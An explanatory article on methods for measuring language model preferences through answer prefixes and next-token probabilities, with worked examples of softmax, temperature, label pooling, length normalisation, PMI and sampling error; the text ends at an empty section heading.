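# Measuring language model preferences with answer prefixes and next-token probabilities

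## What does it mean to read a preference from a model's next-token probabilities?

A language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and researchers now ask them what they would choose as well as what is true. For example, they might ask, "Would you rather (A) summarise a report or (B) write a poem?" One way to record the answer is to let the model reply and note which option it names. Repeating the question may produce the other option, because chat systems normally pick their words partly at random.

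The other way is to write the opening of the model's reply, "I prefer option (", so that few continuations make sense. The model computes a probability for each continuation before producing any of them. A researcher with access to these probabilities can read off that A gets, say, 72% and B 26%, without having the model write a reply.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used almost exactly this design on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew up 64 activities, asked the model which of two it would prefer, started its reply with an open bracket, and compared the model's scores for A and B. They did this for all 4,032 ordered pairs of activities and used the results to give each activity an Elo rating, which is how chess players are rated from their wins and losses. The ratings followed an order most people would have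 guessed: 2465 for "Be trusted with something important to someone", 1374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people of their savings.

### From text to probabilities

Language models read and produce tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that all these models share. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling step picks one token, the system appends it to the text, and the loop repeats.

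The probabilities come from raw scores. For each token *i* the model outputs a number $z_i$, its logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. *JET* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate answers, points out that this total includes every token in the vocabulary. Some probability therefore always goes to tokens that are not answers.

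An invented vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the text so far ends with "I prefer option (" and the model outputs these logits:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 71.8% | 88.1% | 54.8% |
| B | 3 | 26.4% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 7.4% |
| the | −1 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 4.5% |

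At temperature 1, A's lead of one logit makes it *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as probable as B. The other tokens' logits don't affect this ratio, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Sofroniew and colleagues could therefore compare the logits for A and B and ignore the rest. Software often reports the natural logarithm of each probability instead. On that scale, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* explains, 0.0 means 100% and lower probabilities have negative values, and adding the values for successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole string.

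Temperature is a sampling setting. The system divides every logit by it before applying the softmax, so a low temperature increases the most probable token's lead and a high one reduces it. As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice, where the system always takes the most probable token. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) used greedy choice to generate answers. In the example above, greedy choice would produce A on every run, so the outputs would not show how close B's probability was to A's.

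A researcher who reads the probabilities stops the loop before sampling. The temperature can still matter, because the same model in the same state gives A 72% or 88% depending on whether the logits have been rescaled. Wasson and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the models they queried through commercial interfaces, so that they got unscaled probabilities.

### The assistant's turn

A model receives a chat as a single string of tokens, although it appears on screen as separate turns. The developer sets a format in advance, called a chat template, which adds special markers where the user's message starts, where it ends, and where the assistant's reply starts. The assistant turn is whatever comes between that last marker and the next closing marker.

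The markers have their effect because of training. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text of every sort, most of it by human authors. Post-training then teaches it to produce the replies of one character, the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist writing a character's lines. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* that standard post-training computes its error signal only on the assistant's tokens and treats the user's words as context. The assistant turn is therefore where developers have directly shaped what the model produces, so it is the natural place to look for the Assistant's choices.

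Anyone with the right access can also write text in the assistant turn. The model predicts the next token the same way whether the earlier tokens came from the model or from a researcher. When a researcher puts "I prefer option (" after the marker that opens the assistant turn and leaves the turn unclosed, the next-token probabilities are probabilities for continuing that partial reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes the same technique for software developers, who used it to skip preambles or force a format.

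In preference work, the prefix has a narrower purpose, which is to make the model's next token its choice of option. Without a prefix, a chat model may open with a pleasantry. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which C was the most probable option letter at the first position, but the model wrote "Sure!" and went on to choose A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a subtler problem, in which the first token looks like an option letter but is just an ordinary word in a sentence. This could happen with the poem question, where the answer "A poem, please" begins with the token A but chooses option B. Ending the prefix with an open bracket makes that misreading much less likely.

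The template determines whose words the model is predicting, but the Assistant's preferences can also show up outside the Assistant's turn. Nguyen wrote prompts in which a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, the model must do. The prompt ends just before the user types the result. Nothing in it favours heads or tails, and before post-training, models mostly stayed near 50%. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 14B put about 83% on the outcome that led to the harmless task, and Llama 3.1 8B about 54%. Nguyen also asked six post-trained models directly which task they would prefer, and read their preferences from the answer letters at the start of the assistant turn. The models preferred the harmless task in all 1,200 comparisons, and the pairs with the widest margins tended to be the ones that most skewed the coin-flip predictions (a correlation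 of 0.46 across models). Nguyen leaves open whether post-training extended the Assistant character's influence beyond its own turn or changed the underlying predictor as a whole.

### History

Researchers read answers from next-token probabilities before they used the method to measure preferences. Early tests of language models scored the full text of each candidate answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) objects that this confuses how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as English. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a broad exam for models, ended every prompt with "Answer:" and took the most probable of the tokens A to D. *Constitutional AI* (2022) showed a model two replies, asked which was less harmful, and used the normalised probabilities of (A) and (B) as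 training targets for a second model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied the method to 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls, and within months *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) described their approach as the de facto standard. Later that year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ended a labelling prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities of the tokens 1 and 2, because this was easy to implement and gave more information than the chosen label alone.

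### What "preference" means

Exam answers, poll answers and training labels all come from the same calculation, so "preference" needs a definition. Here it means a tendency to choose one option over another under stated conditions, including the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, the prefix, and any character the prompt tells the model to play. "The model prefers poems" is shorthand for a claim that specifies these conditions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave each of many tasks a utility, a number fitted to show how strongly the model's pairwise choices favoured it. They then trained a probe to predict those utilities from the model's internal activity. Under an evil persona, the probe's response changed sign.

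Another condition of the measurement is whether the choice has consequences. The poem question requires only a statement. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the model names its choice on the first line and must then do the task it picked. The paper calls these choices revealed, a term economists use for preferences inferred from what people do. *Social Priors* (2026) borrows the design but reads the choice from the first-token probabilities of the two letters, using a pool of 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks and allowing the model to opt out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts a choice between two abstract values as stated and a choice of action in a described dilemma as revealed, even though the model doesn't carry out the action. The first definition of "revealed" requires more of the model, and results under the two definitions should probably not be pooled.

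A reading of 72% for A does not imply that the model would enjoy summarising the report or be worse off without it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal representations of emotions influence the choices they measured, but they say this does not imply subjective experience. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but they think models reflect the people who shaped them rather than having opinions of their own. Wasson and colleagues concede that even treating a probability as a preference is an assumption. They measure the probabilities before the model does any reasoning, and models that elaborate first can reach different conclusions.

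A preference is also different from a belief about a fact, although *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses the word "preference" for the normalised probabilities a model gives to options A to D on benchmark questions. Those questions have an answer key, so one can check how often a model is right when it puts 70% on an answer. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* reports that the percentages do not match the success rate, but that answers with higher probabilities are more likely to be right. A preference between reports and poems has no answer key, so evidence that the probability is meaningful has to come from elsewhere, such as whether the model makes the same choice when the question is reworded or whether that choice fits its other choices.

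In much of the AI literature, "preferences" means people's preferences. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether an assistant applies a user's stored preference when the situation calls for it and ignores it otherwise. Training labels made by models are also indirectly about people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as a proxy for the probability that a human would pick one reply over another, and Lee and colleagues evaluated theirs by agreement with human labels. A labelling model has therefore made a mistake if it puts 90% on a summary people dislike. Putting 90% on writing the poem isn't a mistake in this sense, because it isn't an estimate of what people prefer.

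Opinion surveys fall in between, because researchers read the model's distribution and then compare it with a human one. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still uses this method, taking the option letters that appear among the 20 most probable first tokens and normalising their probabilities. But a probability of 60% on an option does not mean that the model expects 60% of people to choose it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that model probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is.

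## How is the measurement made, step by step?

The measurement produces three numbers from one question: the total probability on the permitted answers, how that probability divides between the options, and the same division on a logarithmic scale. The example is still the choice between (A) summarising a report and (B) writing a poem. Most of the work is in preparing the text, which is also where most mistakes can happen, and the arithmetic afterwards is short.

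### Preparing the text

The question has to present both options and ask for an answer that fits into one token. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They labelled the violations Situation 1 and Situation 2 and told the model to "Respond with only a number". *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* also demonstrates the answer format, using three short exchanges before the survey question. Each exchange asks "What is 1+1?", with the correct answer under a different letter each time, so the examples don't hint at a value or favour a letter.

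The position of the instruction in the prompt can also affect the result. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small chat models classify single sentences from two benchmarks. Moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered every model's accuracy on both benchmarks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. On longer reasoning questions, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. Many preference questions are short, so a researcher who compares hundreds of pairs should use the same layout for all of them.

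The next step is to choose the option labels, the short symbols that stand for the options. Each label should be a single token, and no two options should share one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of "very positive" and "very negative", which the probability of the first token cannot separate because both begin with "very". "Option A" and "Option B" would fail for the same reason. A fragment of a long label can also be ambiguous. For example, earlier studies read "Ab" as "Abbreviation", although it can also begin "About". Single letters avoid both problems. Karmakar and Chatterjee confirmed that the tokenizers of their five main models represent each letter from A to J as one token.

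The researcher then enters the question as the user's message in the model's chat template and opens the assistant turn without closing it. Chat-formatting software often closes each turn automatically. If it adds a closing marker after the prefix, the model predicts what follows a finished reply, so the probabilities for A and B don't measure its answer to the question.

The answer prefix, "I prefer option (", comes last. The researcher reads the options' probabilities at the scored position, which is right after the bracket. Wasson and colleagues used no prefix and scored the first token of the reply. The remaining steps are the same either way.

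The tokenization is worth checking before running anything, because some tokenizers can merge a bracket and a letter into a single token, "(A". If the model normally receives the merged token, a bare bracket is an unnatural place to end the prefix. The researcher can tokenize the prefix alone and then with the label attached. The second list of tokens should equal the first plus one token.

### From raw scores to a choice probability

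The model now processes the whole string once, which is known as a forward pass, and outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary at the scored position. The log-probability of a token *t*, given the text *x*, is

$$\ln p(t \mid x) = z_t - a - \ln \sum_{v} e^{z_v - a}, \qquad a = \max_v z_v$$

This is the logarithm of the softmax. *JET* subtracts the largest logit, *a*, before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a very large logit would otherwise be too large for a computer to store. The subtraction doesn't change the result.

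Suppose the model puts 0.72 on A, 0.24 on B and 0.04 on all other tokens together. Three quantities follow:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Option mass | $M = p(A) + p(B)$ | 0.96 |
| Choice probability of A | $q(A) = p(A) / M$ | 0.75 |
| Log-odds of A over B | $\ell = \ln \dfrac{p(A)}{p(B)}$ | ln 3 = 1.10 |

The option mass is the total probability on the permitted answers. Dividing each answer's probability by it gives the choice probabilities, which add up to one but don't show how large the option mass was. *JET* gives an example in which two candidates have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. The first then has a choice probability of 0.75 and log-odds of 1.10, even though 92% of the probability is on other outputs. The researcher should therefore save the option mass with every reading, since a low value may mean that the model was about to output something other than a choice.

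In Wasson and colleagues' study, the average probability mass on labels 1 and 2 together was 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. Gemini occasionally put some probability on words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. At these values, it makes almost no difference whether one reports $p(A)$ or $q(A)$.

Elsewhere, the choice between raw and normalised probabilities makes a large difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, once from the raw probability of the chosen letter and once from the normalised probability. Over 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two errors differed by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Part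 of the average difference came from a mismatch in how the researchers identified the model's answer, and without that mismatch it was 0.114. The differences were largest when prompts contained worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, which spread the first token's probability over words that were not labels. Researchers who report "the probability of A" should state whether it is raw or normalised.

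The log-odds, $\ell = \ln\,[q(A)/(1-q(A))]$, put the choice probability on an unbounded scale. Zero means indifference, and exchanging A and B only changes the sign. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about ten and raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. When each label is one token, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, $z_A - z_B$. Temperature divides the log-odds just as it divides the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 would double log-odds of 1.10 to 2.20.

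In pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
text   = open_assistant_turn(question) + "I prefer option ("
logits = model(tokenise(text)) at the last position
p      = softmax(logits)

p_A = sum of p[t] for every token t that spells label A
p_B = sum of p[t] for every token t that spells label B

option_mass = p_A + p_B
choice_A    = p_A / option_mass
log_odds    = log(p_A) - log(p_B)

save text, p_A, p_B, option_mass, choice_A, log_odds
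```

This measurement covers only one order of the options. A full study repeats it with the options swapped, because position influences many models' answers.

One run per order is enough in principle, since nothing random happens before sampling. In practice, the numbers can vary slightly with the computing setup. When *JET* ran the same model on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam with two software backends for one graphics card, the most probable answer changed on 328 questions (about 2%). Small rounding differences alone can change which of two options is more probable when their log-odds are near zero.

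### One label, several tokens

The pseudocode sums over "every token that spells label A" because there is often more than one. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "A", " A" with a leading space, and a newline followed by "A". A reader would treat them as the same answer, but the model assigns each its own probability.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, dealt with this in a study of how a model responds to descriptions of pain and pleasure. They used Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model with public weights. In their game the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but the prompt attaches a stated degree of pain to picking 3 or of pleasure to picking 2. They measured the preference for 2 over 3 as a difference in logits. First, however, they pooled all the single-token variants of each digit by log-sum-exp. For a label A with the set of variants $V_A$,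 the pooled logit is

$$\tilde z_A = \ln \sum_{v \in V_A} e^{z_v}$$

and the log-odds become $\tilde z_A - \tilde z_B$. This has the same effect as adding the variants' probabilities. Adding the logits themselves would be a mistake, because it would amount to multiplying the probabilities.

To see what pooling changes, suppose the probabilities in the worked example were spread out like this:

| Token | Label A | Label B |
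|---|---|---|
| Letter alone | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Space and letter | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Newline and letter | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pooled | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Counting only the bare letters gives an option mass of 0.72 and a choice probability of 69% for A. Pooling raises these to 0.96 and 75%. Each answer's pool should contain only tokens that begin that answer.

Besides the logit difference, Bianco and Shiller reported the probability of the token "2" among the whole vocabulary and its share of the combined probability of "2" and "3". This share isolates the trade-off they cared about but leaves out "1", which was also a permitted answer. With three or more options, a study needs to state which ones the denominator includes, although the log-odds between two options do not depend on that choice.

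Pooling can't fix a misplaced space in the prompt. Many exam-style tests end with "Answer:", and the usual next token is a letter with a space before it. If the researcher ends the prompt with that space, the model has to continue with a bare letter, which is a less usual way to split the same text. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper on tokenization that shares its main title with the study of stated and revealed values, compared the two conventions on 15 models. All of them scored higher on MMLU when the space was kept with the letter, usually by less than 3 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 61.5% to 63.9%. The largest gain was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the right continuation of a passage. On MMLU, the change also moved that model from below Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to above it.

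Santurkar and colleagues put the space before the answer letter in the prompt, while Hendrycks and colleagues attached it to the letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, using numbers as labels removed the issue, because its tokenizer separates a space from the digit that follows. Ending the prefix with an open bracket also avoids it, since no space belongs between the bracket and the letter.

### When the interface returns only the most probable tokens

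A researcher who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities usually return only a short list of the most likely tokens. Wasson and colleagues received the top 5 tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the top 8 from Grok and the top 20 from Gemini. If both labels are on the list, researchers can still calculate the choice probability and the log-odds, which depend only on the two labels' probabilities. But when a preference is strong, the less likely label may be missing from the list.

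*Representational Equality* fills such gaps with a rule it takes from Santurkar and colleagues. Let *I* be the set of returned tokens, *r* the probability they leave over, and *K* the number of permitted options missing from the list. Each missing option *u* receives

$$\tilde p_u = \min\!\left(\frac{r}{K},\; p_{\text{cap}}\right), \qquad r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i \in I} p_i\right)$$

where $p_{\text{cap}}$ is the smallest probability among the permitted options that did appear. The rule shares the leftover probability equally among the missing options but never ranks one of them above an option on the list. The researchers then renormalise over all the options.

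Suppose an interface returns five tokens. A has probability 0.900, and four tokens that are not answers have 0.050, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005. B is missing. The five probabilities add up to 0.985, so *r* is 0.015, and the rule assigns all of it to B. The choice probability of A is then 98.4%, and the log-odds are ln 60, or 4.09.

That estimate for B is too high. The last token on the list has a probability of 0.005, so B's missing token can have at most that. The choice probability of A is then at least 99.4%, and the log-odds are at least ln 180, or 5.19. If B has several token variants, each missing variant could have a probability of up to 0.005, as long as their sum stays within the leftover total. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for *Representational Equality*, which compares whole distributions of survey answers, but an error of more than 1 in the log-odds is substantial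 for a preference study that uses them. Recording "at least 5.19" would be safer than entering a made-up value.

The rule's fallback suits preference research even less. If the list contains no usable option, *Representational Equality* assigns every option equal probability. In a two-option preference question, this would look like perfect indifference even though nothing was measured, so it is better to mark the reading as missing.

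Longer lists leave out fewer labels, but some can still be missing. When Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 tokens, the list included all the labels for 98% of the examples on a film-review sentiment benchmark, but for only 79% on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. The missing letters had very little probability, and on every benchmark the list captured more than 96% of the labels' total probability. Missing labels are therefore mostly a problem for log-odds, which are sensitive to small probabilities.

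### Scoring the full text of an answer

A researcher can also do without labels and score the wording of each option. The prefix might be "Given a free afternoon, I would choose", and the candidates "poetry" and "summarising a report". For a candidate *c* with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the model gives the probability of each token in view of the prompt and the candidate's earlier tokens. The candidate's score is the sum of their logarithms:

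$$s(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The total probability of the string is $e^{s(c)}$, and dividing it by the sum of these probabilities over all candidates gives choice probabilities as before. The researcher supplies the tokens, so the model has to process every candidate but doesn't have to generate any text. Software can process the shared prompt once and reuse the result for each candidate. In *JET*'s tests, this reuse and related changes to memory handling made scoring a little over twice as fast, with identical outputs.

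*JET* leaves the end-of-turn marker off each candidate, so the score for "poetry" also includes every longer reply that begins with "poetry", such as "poetry, but only if it rhymes". Adding the marker would restrict the score to the exact answer. Each candidate's share also depends on which other candidates are listed. If a researcher accidentally lists the 0.02 candidate from *JET*'s example twice, the 0.06 candidate's share falls from 75% to 60%.

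Length is a bigger difficulty. Each further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense saw this when Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions into topics: it chose short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The standard remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

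$$s_{\text{norm}}(c) = \frac{s(c)}{n}, \qquad e^{s_{\text{norm}}(c)} = \sqrt[n]{p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x)}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much this step matters. Suppose "poetry" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and "summarising a report" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.036.

| Scoring rule | "poetry" | "summarising a report" | Winner |
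|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −2.30 | −3.32 | poetry |
| Divided by number of tokens | −2.30 | −1.11 | report |
| Divided by number of characters | −0.38 | −0.17 | report |
| Divided by (number of tokens)$^{0.1}$ | −2.30 | −2.98 | poetry |

Every row uses the same model probabilities, and only the rule changes. The report wins under full normalisation because its second and third tokens are easy to predict after the first, which raises its average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same effect in their topic task. After normalisation, the model no longer favoured short names but chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &".

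The last row of the table uses a compromise that *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested on models that take images as well as text. It divides by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, which the researcher chooses to set the strength of the correction. In the poetry example, the winner changes at a power of about one third, and the question gives no basis for choosing a power. The paper found that length normalisation improved accuracy when the correct answer was the shorter one and reduced it when it was the longer one, so the average gain was small or negative.

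Another option is to count characters instead of tokens. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that this often worked better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but not for every way of training the model. Preference questions, unlike exam questions, have no answer key to help researchers decide between such rules, so they should choose one before looking at the results.

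### Competition between wordings

Even when candidates are the same length, full-text scoring has a problem that labels avoid. A model can express one choice in many ways, which all share the same total probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, where "surface forms" are the different wordings of an answer. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name.

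The same can happen with preferences. Suppose a model would choose the poem 60% of the time, but splits this among "a poem" (0.25), "poetry" (0.20) and "some verse" (0.15). It would choose the report the other 40% of the time, and nearly always writes "a summary" (0.35). A researcher who compares only "a poem" with "a summary" finds that the report scores higher, 0.35 to 0.25.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of each answer. They divide the answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short neutral one:

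$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. In one example, GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". Dividing each probability by the answer's probability after "because" alone gave the more sensible "it was 3 AM" the higher score. Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, this score was the best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets. It did badly on HellaSwag, where the largest GPT-3 reached 54% accuracy with it and 77% with length normalisation.

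To test their explanation, they reversed some of the questions. Instead of scoring two causes for one event, they scored the event after each cause, for example "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored string is the same for both options, so its wording and length can't favour either one. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the second wording about 55 times less probable. In the reversed direction, the event had a log-probability of about −12 after either wording. This is good evidence that wordings compete, but weaker evidence that competition explains most of the errors. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring from 69% to 73% for the largest GPT-2 but lowered it from 85% to 84% for the largest GPT-3.

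PMI needs extra care when measuring preferences. On an exam question, an answer's probability after a neutral prompt is a source of distortion, so dividing by it improves the measurement. But if the neutral prompt for a preference question is "I prefer", the probability of "poetry" after it may already reflect a liking for poetry, and dividing by it would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. A neutral prompt with no content, such as "Answer:", is less likely to cause this problem. The choice of neutral prompt can change which option ranks higher. In the earlier example, if "poetry" has a probability of 0.020 after the neutral prompt and "summarising a report" has 0.012, the ratios are 5 and 3, and poetry ranks higher. If the second probability is 0.003 instead, the ratios are 5 and 12, and summarising a report ranks higher.

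Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combined the two corrections by taking the geometric mean for each label and then dividing it by a baseline averaged over five inputs without content, including an empty string and "N/A". For Llama 3.1 8B with five worked examples in the prompt, this raised the average score over eight classification tasks from 54 to 64 out of 100. Length normalisation alone gave 55. Dividing by the baseline without first normalising for length gave only 15, because short labels have high baselines and the division penalised them too heavily. The combined method did worse than raw probabilities on the two tasks with the fewest labels, which most resemble a choice between two options.

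### Labels or full texts

For a chat model and a question that lists its options, labels are usually the better choice. The model can compare the full options in the prompt, but the score comes from two single-token labels, so it needs no length correction and rare wording doesn't lower an option's score. Holtzman and colleagues concede that their method doesn't allow this comparison, because it scores each answer without showing the model the others. Labels do introduce preferences for particular letters and positions, which the researcher has to measure separately.

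Using labels also requires a model that can answer with a letter, which training on ordinary web text does not teach. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate add-on to a small language model for each of 150 people, using the web pages in that person's search history. On a set of four-option control questions, the adapted models did no better than chance when the researchers read the letters, but scored 70% to 72% when they scored the answer texts. Conversely, *Punching Above Their Weight* found that training a model to produce the right label did not reliably improve its ranking of the answers' full texts.

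Full-text scoring is therefore the natural choice for models without chat training. It also suits questions where listing the options would suggest an answer that the model would not otherwise generate. It can work well on stronger models too: in *JET*, Qwen3.5-27B answered 85% of the MMLU questions correctly when scored by summed log-probabilities, without labels or length normalisation. When measuring preferences, the researcher can reduce the difficulties with full-text scoring by choosing options of similar length and familiarity, such as "writing poems" and "writing reports".

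Reporting results under more than one scoring rule shows whether the conclusion depends on the rule. Wigbels and colleagues did this when they tested whether each add-on, which had learned from one person's history, made the model's answers more like that person's. Under length normalisation, agreement with the person's answers on 36 knowledge questions rose by 5 percentage points. Under a length-normalised version of PMI, it fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that the apparent gain came from the models' preference for generic answer strings.

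## What does a probability show that one sampled answer does not?

Calculating a choice probability takes more work than recording one sampled answer, but it shows how strongly the model tends toward an option. In the worked example, the report has a choice probability of 0.75, so a sampled answer is the report three times in four and the poem otherwise. The greedy answer is always A, and it would still be A if the probability were 0.51 or 0.99.

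The lost information matters when a researcher compares two versions of a question. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies. Suppose a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51. The greedy answer changes, so the model looks very sensitive to price. If the cut instead raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the greedy answer stays the same and price seems not to matter, although the change in probability is 24 times as large.

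### Sampling error

Asking the question many times recovers the probability, but slowly. Count each A as 1 and each B as 0. If A has probability *p*, a single reply has mean *p* and variance

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The share of A's among *n* independent replies has this variance divided by *n*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true probability, is the square root:

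$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.75, this gives:

| Sampled replies | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,875 | 0.010 |

With 100 sampled replies, the 95% margin of error is still more than 8 percentage points either way. Taking 1,875 samples for each of Sofroniew and colleagues' 4,032 pairs of activities would have required over 7.5 million replies, whereas reading the probabilities required one forward pass per pair.

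Strong preferences are easy to measure by sampling in percentage points, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, but not in log-odds. If A has a probability of 0.99, there is a 37% chance that 100 replies contain no B. At 0.999, the chance is 90%. In both cases, the log-odds calculated from 100 A's would be infinite, while the token probabilities would give 4.6 and 6.9.

A study that only reports an average over many questions needs less precision on each one, but sampling still adds noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of such an average into two parts. For *n* questions with one sampled reply each, it is

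$$\frac{\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ reflects differences between the questions, and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the sampling noise. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Reading the probabilities removes the sampling noise, which is two thirds of the total variance. The rest depends on which questions the researcher happened to choose, and only more questions can reduce it.

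Greedy answers also have no sampling noise, but they turn every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. In the same example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the average is no more precise than with sampled answers.

### When sampled answers and probabilities agree

Sampled frequencies and token probabilities measure the same thing under narrow conditions. The reply must be only a label, the prompt and any prefix must be identical, and sampling must use temperature 1 and the full vocabulary. Each reply is then a random draw from the distribution the researcher would have read, so the share of A's converges on the token probability of A. If some replies are not permitted answers, the share of A's among the valid replies converges on the choice probability of A.

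*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choosing the moral of a fable and compared the accuracy of the letter sampled at temperature 1 with that of the most probable letter. On 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 70.0% of the time by the sampled letter and 71.0% by the most probable one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.0% and 81.5%, and the margins of error overlapped for both models. This is mild evidence that the two methods agree, since they can reach the same accuracy while disagreeing on individual questions.

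Any other temperature breaks the match. If two options have choice probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, sampling at temperature *T* produces the first with probability

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between answers A and B, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 and A's share rises from 75% to 90%. At 0.2, A's share rises to 99.6%, and at 2 it falls to 63%. Taking more samples doesn't correct this, because A's share converges on the temperature-adjusted probability instead of the original 75%. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different preferences only because they used different temperatures.

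A researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the log-odds of the sampled answers by the temperature. In the example, 0.5 × ln 9 = ln 3, which corresponds to the original probability of 0.75. This doesn't work at temperature zero, where B never appears. It also fails if the system drops unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do by default. For example, a system that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 70% of the probability would discard B and answer A every time.

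### Reading the probability inside a written reply

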